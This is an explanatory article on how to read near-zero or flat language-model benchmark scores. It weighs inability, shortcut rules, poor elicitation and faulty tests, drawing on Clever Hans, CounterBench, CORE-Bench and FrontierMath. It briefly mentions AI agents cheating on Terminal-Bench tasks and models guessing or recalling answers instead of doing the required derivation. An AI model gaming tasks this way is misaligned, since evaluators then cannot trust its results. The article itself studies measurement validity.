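# Interpreting benchmark failure: inability or shortcut use in language models

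## What can a near-zero or flat score mean?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task, together with its scoring rule, is called an item. Researchers use benchmarks to measure the abilities of language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. High scores have long drawn more suspicion than low ones, because a model may have seen the answers during training or found an easier way to reach them. A low score on a logic test may mean that the model cannot do logic, as most readers conclude, but the score alone is weak evidence for that.

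Suppose a causal reasoning test has 500 yes/no items, 100 at each of five levels. An item at the lowest level describes two variables, such as rainfall and crop yield, and asks whether changing one would change the other. Each further level adds two variables, so the top level has ten. A series of item groups like this, meant to get steadily harder, is called a difficulty ladder. Half the correct answers at each level are "yes", so the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 50%. A model scores within a few points of 50% at every level. This score is flat, meaning that accuracy stays about the same along the whole ladder.

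Perhaps the model has no grasp of causal structure and is guessing. That would be inability, meaning it cannot do the task under any reasonable test conditions.

The model may instead be following a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on some items without the reasoning the item is meant to test. For example, it might answer "yes" whenever the two variables appear in the same sentence. If the test's makers placed the variables without regard to the answer, this rule is right half the time at every level of the ladder. Response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question, has the same effect. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on this test because half the correct answers are "yes".

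A third possibility is that the model can do the task but the test did not bring out the ability. For example, the instructions may have required a one-word reply from a model that needs to work through the variables in writing first. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for changing the prompts, tools, number of attempts or training to bring out an ability the model already has.

Finally, the score may come from a test fault, which is a defect in the items, scoring, output limits or software that makes a capable model fail. For example, if a software error shuffled the answer key, a model that solved every item would score about 50%.

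*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if someone might come to the party, it doesn't follow that they probably will. Two of the smaller models scored close to 50%, Qwen3 0.6B with 54.8% and Llama 3.1 8B with 46.3%, but for different reasons. On questions without negation, Qwen said "yes" nearly every time, so it was right on 99.7% of those where the answer was "yes" and 3.0% of those where it was "no". Llama had no such preference and scored near chance on every kind of question. It also lost points because 14.3% of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no" and counted as wrong.

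Hasan and colleagues distinguished such cases by reporting the lower of each model's accuracy on the "yes" items and its accuracy on the "no" items. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, one that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that reasons competently scores close to 1. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best scored 0.675. But the team had switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the scores don't show how well those models would do with it on.

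A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions, as results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, show. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark in March, humans scored 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness let GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

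Better models account for part of the climb from 0.26%, so the evidence about elicitation comes from the comparison within one model. ARC Prize doesn't regard the standard harness as defective. It holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the puzzles under those conditions, and it will now publish both figures. The choice of "reasonable conditions" in the definition of inability therefore depends partly on what one wants to know. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a practical version of the distinction in its guidance. It says evaluators should separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix.

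A near-zero score can mean that the test is faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 computer tasks that no AI agent had passed without cheating. For 47 of them, the failures were not good evidence that the task was hard, in 14 cases because the reference solution was broken. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for a valid score: a model should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the model succeeded. Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate the first condition, and careless grading violates the second.

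### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a shortcut comes from a horse named Hans, which the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums and seemed to read numerals and know the calendar. A commission found no trickery in 1904. In *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the experiments that explained the performance.

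Pfungst tested the horse Hans on the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans read numerals off cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the totals.

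Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans was relying on sight. He was right in 6% of trials when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so Pfungst could rule out discomfort as something that was masking a real ability.

The cue was a movement of the head. After posing a problem, questioners bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. They did this without knowing it. Pfungst could also give the cue on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, Hans answered 14.

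Hans's wrong answer of 14 is what the rule "tap until the head goes up" produces when the head goes up late, rather than a mistake in arithmetic. The same rule explains the 98%. Hans was also biased toward answering 3 under all sorts of conditions, so Pfungst gave little weight to the occasions when 3 was correct.

### How a shortcut produces failure

More than a century later, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many such cases from machine learning and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Only some of the rules a network might follow fit its training data, and only some of those also work on new data of the same kind, which is all that ordinary testing checks. Both the intended solution and shortcuts pass such tests, but only the intended solution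 keeps working when the data differ systematically.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

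If the test's makers had swapped the positions, putting every star where the moons used to be, a pure position rule would have been wrong every time. So the same rule can score 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on how the pictures are arranged. People usually bring up shortcuts to explain scores that are too high, but shortcuts also produce scores that are too low when they no longer lead to the right answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern of this kind between two similar tests of causal reasoning, where models with high scores on CLADDER scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench.

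A shortcut rule can also fail because the test items lack the cue it relies on. BERT, an early language model, beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not", a case that Geirhos and colleagues include in their collection. If "not" never occurs in a set of items, a rule like this gives the same answer every time. That looks like plain response bias, and it scores 50% on a balanced yes/no test. "Shortcut" therefore has a slightly wider sense here than in the 2020 definition. It includes any rule that gets some items right without the intended reasoning, even if the rule does not do well on the benchmark in question.

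Geirhos and colleagues also recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain what it did, a maxim adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on interpreting animal behavior. The maxim helps prevent overrating success, but failure needs equally careful interpretation because a system can have an ability and not show it on a given occasion. Philosophers describe this as a gap between competence and performance.

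Inability and shortcut use can both explain the same failure. Hans could not add, and he followed a shortcut. A model may likewise fall back on a simple rule because it has no better way to answer. *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge about France, reports several models that score at chance level and mostly pick one letter ("D" for Claire-7B, "C" for CroissantLLM Chat, "B" for Luciole-1B). Some base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, showed the same habit, but a few worked examples removed most of it. For the base version of Gemma-4-E2B, the share of answers that would have to change letter to match the spread of correct letters fell from 38.3% to 11.2%. The examples did not have this effect on the chance-level models. This may be because the base models were unfamiliar with the format while the chance-level models lacked the knowledge, though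 a stronger intervention than a few examples might still remove the habit.

Work on hard science problems gives more direct evidence that models use shortcuts as a fallback. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions in which a model had guessed, searched for or recalled an answer instead of doing the derivation the problem called for. On problems they failed to solve soundly, the strongest models did this 24–28% of the time and the weakest 56–64%. Across models, the correlation between this rate and accuracy was −0.86.

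Ren and colleagues then told three strong models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. On a mix of olympiad problems and harder ones, the strictest instruction reduced the share of shortcut solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Sound solutions also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, while abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. On competition mathematics alone, however, one version of the instruction raised sound solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. So in some cases the models took shortcuts on problems they could solve soundly, and in others they seem to have had little ability to do so. The second conclusion is less secure, because a strict instruction can suppress honest work too. In physics, it cut sound solutions from 26.7% to 20.9%.

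A failed benchmark may thus reflect both inability and shortcut use, so it is better to ask what produced the answers and, separately, whether the model could have done otherwise. Hans tapped in response to head movements and could not answer without them. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly all the probability questions, but it was tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the result doesn't show whether it could have done otherwise.

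### Shapes of scores

The pattern of scores along a difficulty ladder narrows the field a little. The table sets out what could lie behind five common shapes.

| Shape | Inability | Shortcut | Ability not elicited | Test fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | No workable method at any level | A rule that is wrong on every item | A missing tool, or no memory between steps | A scorer that rejects correct answers |
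| Chance throughout | Guessing | A constant answer, or a cue unrelated to the correct one | One-word replies where the task needs working | A shuffled answer key |
| Below chance | Guessing alone does not explain it | A cue that points the wrong way | A prompt that draws replies with no usable answer | Ambiguous wording, or a reversed key |
| Sudden collapse | A level that needs something the model lacks | A cue that disappears at that level | Too little reasoning effort from that level on | An output limit that cuts off long answers |
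| Gentle decline | Errors that add up over more steps | A rule that fits fewer items at each level | Effort set too low for longer items | A growing share of broken items |

When the answer is a number or a program, blind guessing almost never succeeds, so a score of zero is what we would expect from guessing. On a balanced yes/no test, guessing would score about 50%. A zero there would be remarkable, because a model that misses every question must be giving answers that are systematically related to the right ones.

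Scores below chance are often more informative than scores at chance, because guessing rarely produces them. A guesser falls below 40% on 100 balanced yes/no items only about one time in fifty. In Hasan and colleagues' study of probability words, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on negated questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 17.5% on those that began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that", so it was plainly not guessing. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that" to invite agreement, so the model may have read the question in a sense that the answer key did not allow for. Hasan and colleagues also call the form ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 7B scored low for a different reason. It got 20.2% overall, but it gave no clear "yes" or "no" 61.5% of the time, and it was right on about half of the questions it did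 answer.

A sudden collapse in a model's score can mean that it has lost a cue it relied on, not that it has reached the limit of its ability. The horse Clever Hans answered well while the questioner stood within three and a half metres. Between three and a half and four metres, the number of correct responses dropped by 60–70%, and beyond four and a half metres there were none. The sums were no harder at those distances, but Hans could no longer see the questioner's head move.

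A gradual decline in score as items get harder looks the most like real difficulty, and small errors at each step can produce it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step item without error about 60% of the time and a twenty-step item about 36% of the time. But a shortcut that works on 90% of the easiest items and 50% of the hardest produces a similar curve.

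## Why would a model score the same on easy and hard questions?

Part of any score on a yes/no test is luck, and a short formula separates the luck from the rest. Suppose a model solves a share k(d) of the items at difficulty d and guesses on all the others, and that a guess is right with probability g, the chance level. Then:

accuracy(d) = k(d) + (1 − k(d))g

On a balanced yes/no test, g is 0.5. A model that solves 40% of the items at some difficulty level also gets half of the remaining 60% right by luck, so it scores 70%. Rearranging the formula gives the share solved, k(d) = (accuracy(d) − g) / (1 − g). A score of 70% therefore means the model solved 40% of the items if they were yes/no questions, 60% if each had four options, and about 70% if it had to write out answers that are hard to guess.

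Educational testers use a more detailed version of the same idea, called item response theory. They take a table of who got which question right and estimate from it both how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ gets an item of difficulty b right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))). That is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% or 0% as the two move apart. The three-parameter model adds a slope a and a floor c:

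P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This has the same form as the guessing formula, with c in place of g and the fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) in place of k(d). In this model, k falls along an S-shaped curve as items get harder, and the slope a sets how abruptly it falls. A flat score means that k isn't falling, and the implications depend on how high the score is.

### Flat at zero, at chance and in between

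If a model scores zero at every difficulty level on a test with written answers, k(d) is zero at every level, which implies that every item is far above the model's ability. This is less plausible for the easiest items than for the hardest, because a well-made test includes items that almost anyone can do. A zero on those items is a reason to suspect that something unrelated to difficulty, such as a missing tool, is blocking every answer.

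The same algebra applies at chance. If accuracy(d) equals g, then k(d) is zero. But luck makes the estimate noisy. On 240 yes/no items, a guesser's score typically differs from 50% by about 3.2 points. The formula doubles that error, so the 95% confidence interval for k extends about 13 points either way. A model could therefore solve one in ten of the easiest items and still have a score that can't be distinguished from guessing.

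A model with a flat score between chance and 100% is doing better than guessing. If it scores 70% at every level of a yes/no ladder, k is 0.4 throughout. A shortcut may fit 40% of the items at each level. The test may instead mix several types of question in the same proportions at every level, with some types the model can do at any length and others it can't do at all. Or the ladder may vary something that doesn't affect the model's performance.

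A model can also score the same on easy and hard questions while solving fewer of the hard ones. Suppose k, the share of questions it can solve without guessing, falls from 0.4 on the easiest questions to 0.2 on the hardest. If a surface cue becomes more reliable as difficulty rises, so that the model's guesses are right 50% of the time on the easiest questions and 62.5% on the hardest, it scores 70% on both.

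All of this assumes that a model guesses whenever it fails to solve an item, which isn't always true. It may misunderstand the question and reason its way to a confident wrong answer. If a model solves half of the yes/no items and consistently misreads the other half, it scores 50%, and the formula gives k = 0, as if it had solved none of them. Nothing in that result shows that the formula doesn't apply, whereas a model that solves 40% and misreads the rest gets k = −20%, which is clearly impossible.

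### CounterBench

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reason about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. The items give the causal links between events with abstract names, so general knowledge doesn't help. In a similar item, plim might cause dorf, dorf might cause trank, and all three might have happened. The question would then be whether trank would have happened without plim. The benchmark now has 1,200 yes/no items, balanced between the two answers, with 240 items for each number of events from five to nine.

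Most of the models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored exactly 50.0% on four of the question types, and Chen and colleagues flagged those scores as the result of the model giving the same answer every time.

The scores alone would have been enough to show that GPT-4o mini was giving a constant answer rather than guessing at random. With 250 items of a type, the chance of getting exactly 125 right by random guessing is close to √(2/(250π)), or about 5%, and the chance of doing so four times in a row is about 6 in a million. Random guessing would have scattered the four scores, typically by about three percentage points each, while a constant answer produces no scatter. GPT-4o mini's score was flat because nothing in these items affected its answer.

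GPT-4o, the larger model, scored 52.8% overall, but this near-chance average does not show that its accuracy was the same at every difficulty level. A model that gets 52.8% at each of the five levels would have this average, and so would one that gets 64% at the lowest level and 50% at the other four. The second model would be solving 28% of the easiest items and guessing on the rest, as we would expect from a weak but real ability. Only the scores for each level can distinguish the two cases.

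Chen and colleagues then tried a structured prompt called CoIn, which leads a model through the causal links step by step and includes worked examples. GPT-4o mini rose from 50.4% to 79.9% and GPT-4o from 52.8% to 89.4%. By the guessing formula, the share of items solved rose from about 1% to 60% for GPT-4o mini and from about 6% to 79% for GPT-4o. If inability means failure under all reasonable test conditions, the original scores were not evidence of it, because the same models did much better with a different prompt.

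It is less clear why the prompt helped. It may have led the models to do reasoning they had been skipping, but its worked examples also show how the test's makers use their terms, including what they mean by "causes". The human testers also had a chance to learn these conventions from the guidelines and practice they received before they started.

If CoIn mainly improved causal reasoning, we might expect it to help on other tests too. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used it with the newer GPT-5.5 on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on. They graded the soundness of the explanation instead of a yes-or-no answer. The score rose from 64.62 to 65.97 with CoIn, and to 67.25 with a different causal prompt. The small gain from CoIn is consistent with the view that it teaches the conventions of one test, though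 a stronger model may also benefit less from the steps.

### The 2026 rerun

Clarke and colleagues reran CounterBench in October 2026 as part of their audit of CLADDER, the older benchmark. They asked for one-word answers, and the models scored near chance, from 48.6% to 52.2%. Among the GPT models, GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest and GPT-4o highest, but the gap was so small that three years of progress had apparently made no difference. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of CLADDER questions, such as their length and whether they contain "not" or "instead of". It scored 79.1% on CounterBench.

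Clarke and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the models have no causal reasoning that transfers. If high scores on CLADDER came from such reasoning, it should have carried over to a test with similar questions. It didn't, so the models had probably learned patterns specific to CLADDER.

Other researchers' results on CounterBench make this hard to accept. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that six leading models scored between 76.7% and 85.7% on it. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues had also tested several open models, including two that appear in the rerun.

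| Model | Score in the rerun | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 52.8%, or 89.4% with CoIn (Chen and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9%, or 50.3% with reasoning | 83.6% (Wang and colleagues) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50.4% | 68.3% (Dai and colleagues) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 50.4% | 58.2% (Dai and colleagues) |

The gap for GPT-5.5 is more than 30 points, and chance accounts for about three points on 1,200 items. The conditions must have differed in the prompt, the way the researchers extracted the answers, or the version of the items.

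The one-word prompt may explain part of the result, because it leaves an ordinary model no room to work through a chain of events. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% when Clarke and colleagues ran them with medium reasoning, which lets a model work in private before it gives its one word. A scrambled answer key would put every language model at chance, but it would have put the random forest there too, and the random forest scored higher.

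Response bias, as with GPT-4o mini, is one possible explanation. No model in the rerun scored exactly 50.0%, so none gave the same answer to all 1,200 items, but they could still have strongly favored one answer. The nine GPT scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is what nine models guessing at random with equal odds would produce. If each had answered "no" 90% of the time regardless of the question, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 points. With so few scores, the difference is only weak evidence against a strong bias.

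Another possible explanation is that the items are ambiguous, though this is an inference from their wording and no one has shown it. "Plim causes dorf" can mean that plim is enough to bring about dorf, or that dorf would not happen without plim. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), which is about using simulations to judge the rules of online communities, draws this distinction between sufficient and necessary causes and treats "X caused Y" as ambiguous between them. Dai and colleagues list CounterBench among the data sets whose questions contain some ambiguity, but they give no count for it. Their manual check covered 50 questions each from CLADDER, another benchmark called CaLM, and their own data.

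Suppose the answer key assumes that an event cannot occur without its stated cause. Then the answer to "Would trank occur without plim?" is "no", and the answer to "Would trank fail to occur without plim?" is "yes". A reader who takes "causes" to mean only "is enough for" can't settle either question, because something else could also cause trank. If forced to answer yes or no, this reader might answer "no" to both, meaning "that doesn't follow". Answering this way scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, whether the questions involve five events or nine.

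Accuracy can't distinguish this from a bias toward "no", and Clarke and colleagues report only accuracy for CounterBench. A count of "yes" replies, split by the correct answer and by whether the question removes a cause or supplies one, would distinguish them. The table gives the share of "yes" replies we should expect.

| The model | Cause removed, answer "yes" | Cause removed, answer "no" | Cause supplied, answer "yes" | Cause supplied, answer "no" |
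|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the key | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes "causes" as "is enough for" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both meanings of "causes" give the same answer to questions that supply a cause, which limits how much the ambiguity can explain. A model with the weaker reading would get all of these questions right, so it would score 50% overall only if nearly every item removed a cause. The wording can't force models into that reading either, or the six models in Wang and colleagues' test would also have scored 50%. Ambiguity could still have played a part if something in the rerun's prompt led the models to one meaning and other prompts led them to the other. Anyone who has the models' answers could check this quickly.

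The higher scores are still not good evidence of causal reasoning. The random forest's 79.1% is a shortcut baseline, the score that a simple method reaches using only surface features. GPT-4o mini with CoIn scored 79.9%, less than a point higher, and four of Wang and colleagues' six models scored within a point of the baseline or below it. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, only a few points above it. Surface features are therefore enough for a respectable score on CounterBench, and a model scoring in this range may or may not have used them.

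The GPT models' low CounterBench scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that they had picked up CLADDER's patterns from training data. When Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLADDER questions, the models' CounterBench scores rose from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. If exposure to CLADDER had raised the GPT models' scores on that benchmark, it should have raised their CounterBench scores too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that the GPT models don't seem to rely on the same transferable features as the forest.

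CLADDER also includes deterministic counterfactual questions, which are much like CounterBench's. This was the only question type on which the random forest's features were useless. The forest scored 48.6% on it, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. That result is evidence against a general inability to answer such questions, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 reasons causally, because the model may have learned subtler patterns from published CLADDER data. The most reasonable conclusion is that the rerun's near-chance scores reflect the test conditions at least in part, and that we can't use them to judge how well these models reason about causes.

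### Hard for whom?

A model's score can also be flat because the benchmark's difficulty ranking is wrong. For example, its designers may have assumed that questions with nine events are harder than questions with five when they aren't.

Adding events to a simple chain makes a question longer but not much harder. If each event depends on the one before it, removing the first removes the last, however many lie between. A model that follows each link correctly 99% of the time would follow all four links of a five-event chain 96% of the time, and all eight links of a nine-event chain 92% of the time. With 240 items per level, noise could easily hide a decline that small. Branching structures and compound questions can make an item much harder than its number of events suggests.

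In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how well such labels match what is hard for models. They collected published results for 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted the Rasch model to these results. This gave every question a difficulty based only on which models got it right. They then compared these difficulties with the usual human measures, such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

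The match was mostly poor. Kordi and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The correlation for answer length was 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

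Sorting MATH questions into difficulty levels by their number of reasoning steps would produce a close to random order. Each level would contain a similar mix of questions that models find easy and hard, so a typical model would get about the same intermediate score at every level, even with an ordinary profile of strengths and weaknesses. Sorting MMLU-Pro questions by answer length would tend to reverse the order, with models scoring higher on the levels labeled harder.

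The fitted difficulties probably measure something real. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fitting. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. When they trained models on a single group, the models improved most on neighboring groups and less on groups further away in difficulty.

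The method has weaknesses. The Rasch model doesn't account for correct guesses, although several of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice. A question whose answer key is wrong will look very hard. A difficulty rating averaged over thousands of mostly older open models may also not reflect how hard the question is for a particular new model.

Another ladder, used in causal reasoning, ranks questions by kind instead of length. Questions about correlation are at the bottom, questions about the effect of an intervention come next, and counterfactuals are at the top. Dai and colleagues found that questions often take simpler reasoning to answer than their rank implies. For example, a question about a drug's effect is about an intervention, but if a coin flip decided who got the drug, comparing the observed recovery rates of the two groups answers it.

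Dai and colleagues generated intervention and counterfactual questions at random, and 57.9% of them had a simpler route of this kind. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 29.3% of the questions with a simpler route and 17.1% of the others. For questions about the effect of a treatment on those who actually received it, the figures were 46.5% and 6.0%. A model could therefore score as well on a level made up mostly of questions with a simpler route as on the level below it, without having mastered anything new.

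The format of a question mattered as much. Dai and colleagues wrote questions drawn from the same kinds of causal structure as symbols, computer code and everyday stories. Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on the symbols, 19.8% on the stories and 16.1% on the code. If a test's makers add variables at each level but also switch from stories to symbols, the effects of the two changes on the score can cancel out.

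Many benchmarks' difficulty levels do reflect how hard the questions are for models. Reasoning Gym, a library of programs released in 2025 that generate puzzles and mathematics problems, lets testers increase settings such as grid size or the number of steps, and models that could handle the easy settings did clearly worse on the hard ones. Such a decline supports the difficulty labels and shows the model's limits. It also makes a flat score from another model on the same items more informative, because those items are already known to produce different scores at different levels.

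Bad difficulty labels can't explain every flat score, however. Relabeling the questions moves the solved ones between levels but doesn't change how many there are. If a model solves 40% of a balanced yes/no test and guesses the rest, it averages 70% however the questions are sorted, so meaningless labels give a flat line at 70%. A flat line at 50% means that the model solves almost nothing or that systematic mistakes cancel out its correct answers. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question of four CounterBench types, so it would have scored 50.0% on them under any difficulty labels.

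## When is the test at fault rather than the model?

Wrong difficulty labels only move a model's successes from one level to another, but a broken item reduces the number of successes. Anthropic engineers write in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable model.

A hundred failures in a row put a tight upper limit on the success rate, since a model that succeeded 3% of the time would fail 100 independent attempts only about one time in twenty. But the grader decides what counts as success, so the result is the same whether the model never finds the answer or the grader never accepts it. The attempts also may not be independent. If every trial fails because the machine has too little memory, the hundred failures have a single cause and provide almost no more evidence than one would.

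Anthropic's rule is practical advice and comes without a count. The 2026 review of unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks found that failure was poor evidence of difficulty for 38% of them, a smaller share than "usually" suggests. The others may well have been hard. When a strong model fails every attempt, there is good reason to inspect the task, but it may turn out to be sound.

The standard check is a reference solution, a worked answer that passes the grader. It proves that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but the grader may still reject others. Anthropic describes a fault of this kind in Terminal-Bench. If the task is to write a script, the instructions don't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, an agent that saves the script elsewhere fails. A reference solution written by someone who knew the folder would still pass. Anthropic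 therefore also recommends writing tasks so that two experts could independently reach the same verdict on an answer.

Some faulty tests penalize models for following the instructions. METR found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. Claude models that stopped at the target failed, while models that ignored it did better.

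### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an AI agent the code and data behind a scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The score rose to 95% after Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found several problems with the test.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports separately the effects of the two changes behind that rise. The benchmark's makers first replaced their own scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works over many steps, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which took Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78%. They then marked eight rejected answers as correct and removed one task that had become impossible because the data it required was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. So about two-thirds of the rise came from better elicitation, and the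 remaining 17 points from repairing the test.

The new scaffold did not help every model. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but the older Opus 4.1, which had led with 51%, fell by almost ten points. The makers were unsure why, but suggested that the newer models might be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that the old scaffold's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The change also moved Opus 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.1, which had scored higher with the old scaffold.

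The grading fault came from a reasonable precaution. Because running the same code twice can give slightly different numbers, the makers had run each task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. With three runs, a standard prediction interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the average. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, however, the standard deviation was zero, so the interval had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. Anthropic's example is an answer of 96.12 where the key had 96.124991...

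Nobody had noticed the problem because the best score was around 20% when the benchmark came out, and few agents got far enough to encounter it. If a fifth of the items reject every correct answer, a model able to solve 20% of all the items loses 4 points, while a model able to solve 95% loses 19. Faults like these explain little of a near-zero score and matter most when a strong model seems to have stopped improving.

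Graders wrongly accept some answers and wrongly reject others, so a fair audit has to check both accepted and rejected answers. Checking only the rejected ones can raise a score but never lower it. The CORE-Bench team mentions that TauBench, a test of customer service agents, counted empty responses as successes.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Most Tier 4 authors were professors or postdocs who did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The tier had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

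Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* changed as well as the models it tested, and its changelog lists several things that had held scores down. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments they read and write) because more and more models were running out. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been wrong about one problem. It regraded the old answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved that problem.

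Another problem had an error in its statement. Epoch corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, but only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The others still failed, so the error had not lowered their scores.

Technical failures also counted as wrong answers. In Epoch's run, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight other problems, and under its rules for that run, Epoch generally marked such problems as incorrect. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, which is very unlikely, its score would have been 19%.

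A larger revision followed after Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected, and that Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to identify suspect problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In June, Epoch released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with errors addressed in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

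Tier 4 was very hard for the models of 2025, and faulty problems can't explain the 5% score at launch. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the other 31 of the 50 would have been good. A perfect model would then have scored 62%, and a score of 5% would have been equivalent to about 8% on the good problems. This is the worst case, since some of the errors may have been harmless. The same correction matters more for later scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version, which would be equivalent to 61% in the worst case.

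Repeated attempts can't show whether a problem is broken or just too hard. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an earlier analysis of the uncorrected problems, found that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that other runs hadn't. Some of the unsolved problems may have had the wrong answer in the key, so a plateau like this doesn't necessarily reflect a limit on the models.

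When several models give the same answer and it doesn't match the key, the test may be at fault. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems had a mistake in its statement, and several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as stated but counted as wrong. Models that are guessing don't converge on the same 12-digit number, so the test's makers should recheck the item when they see an answer like this.

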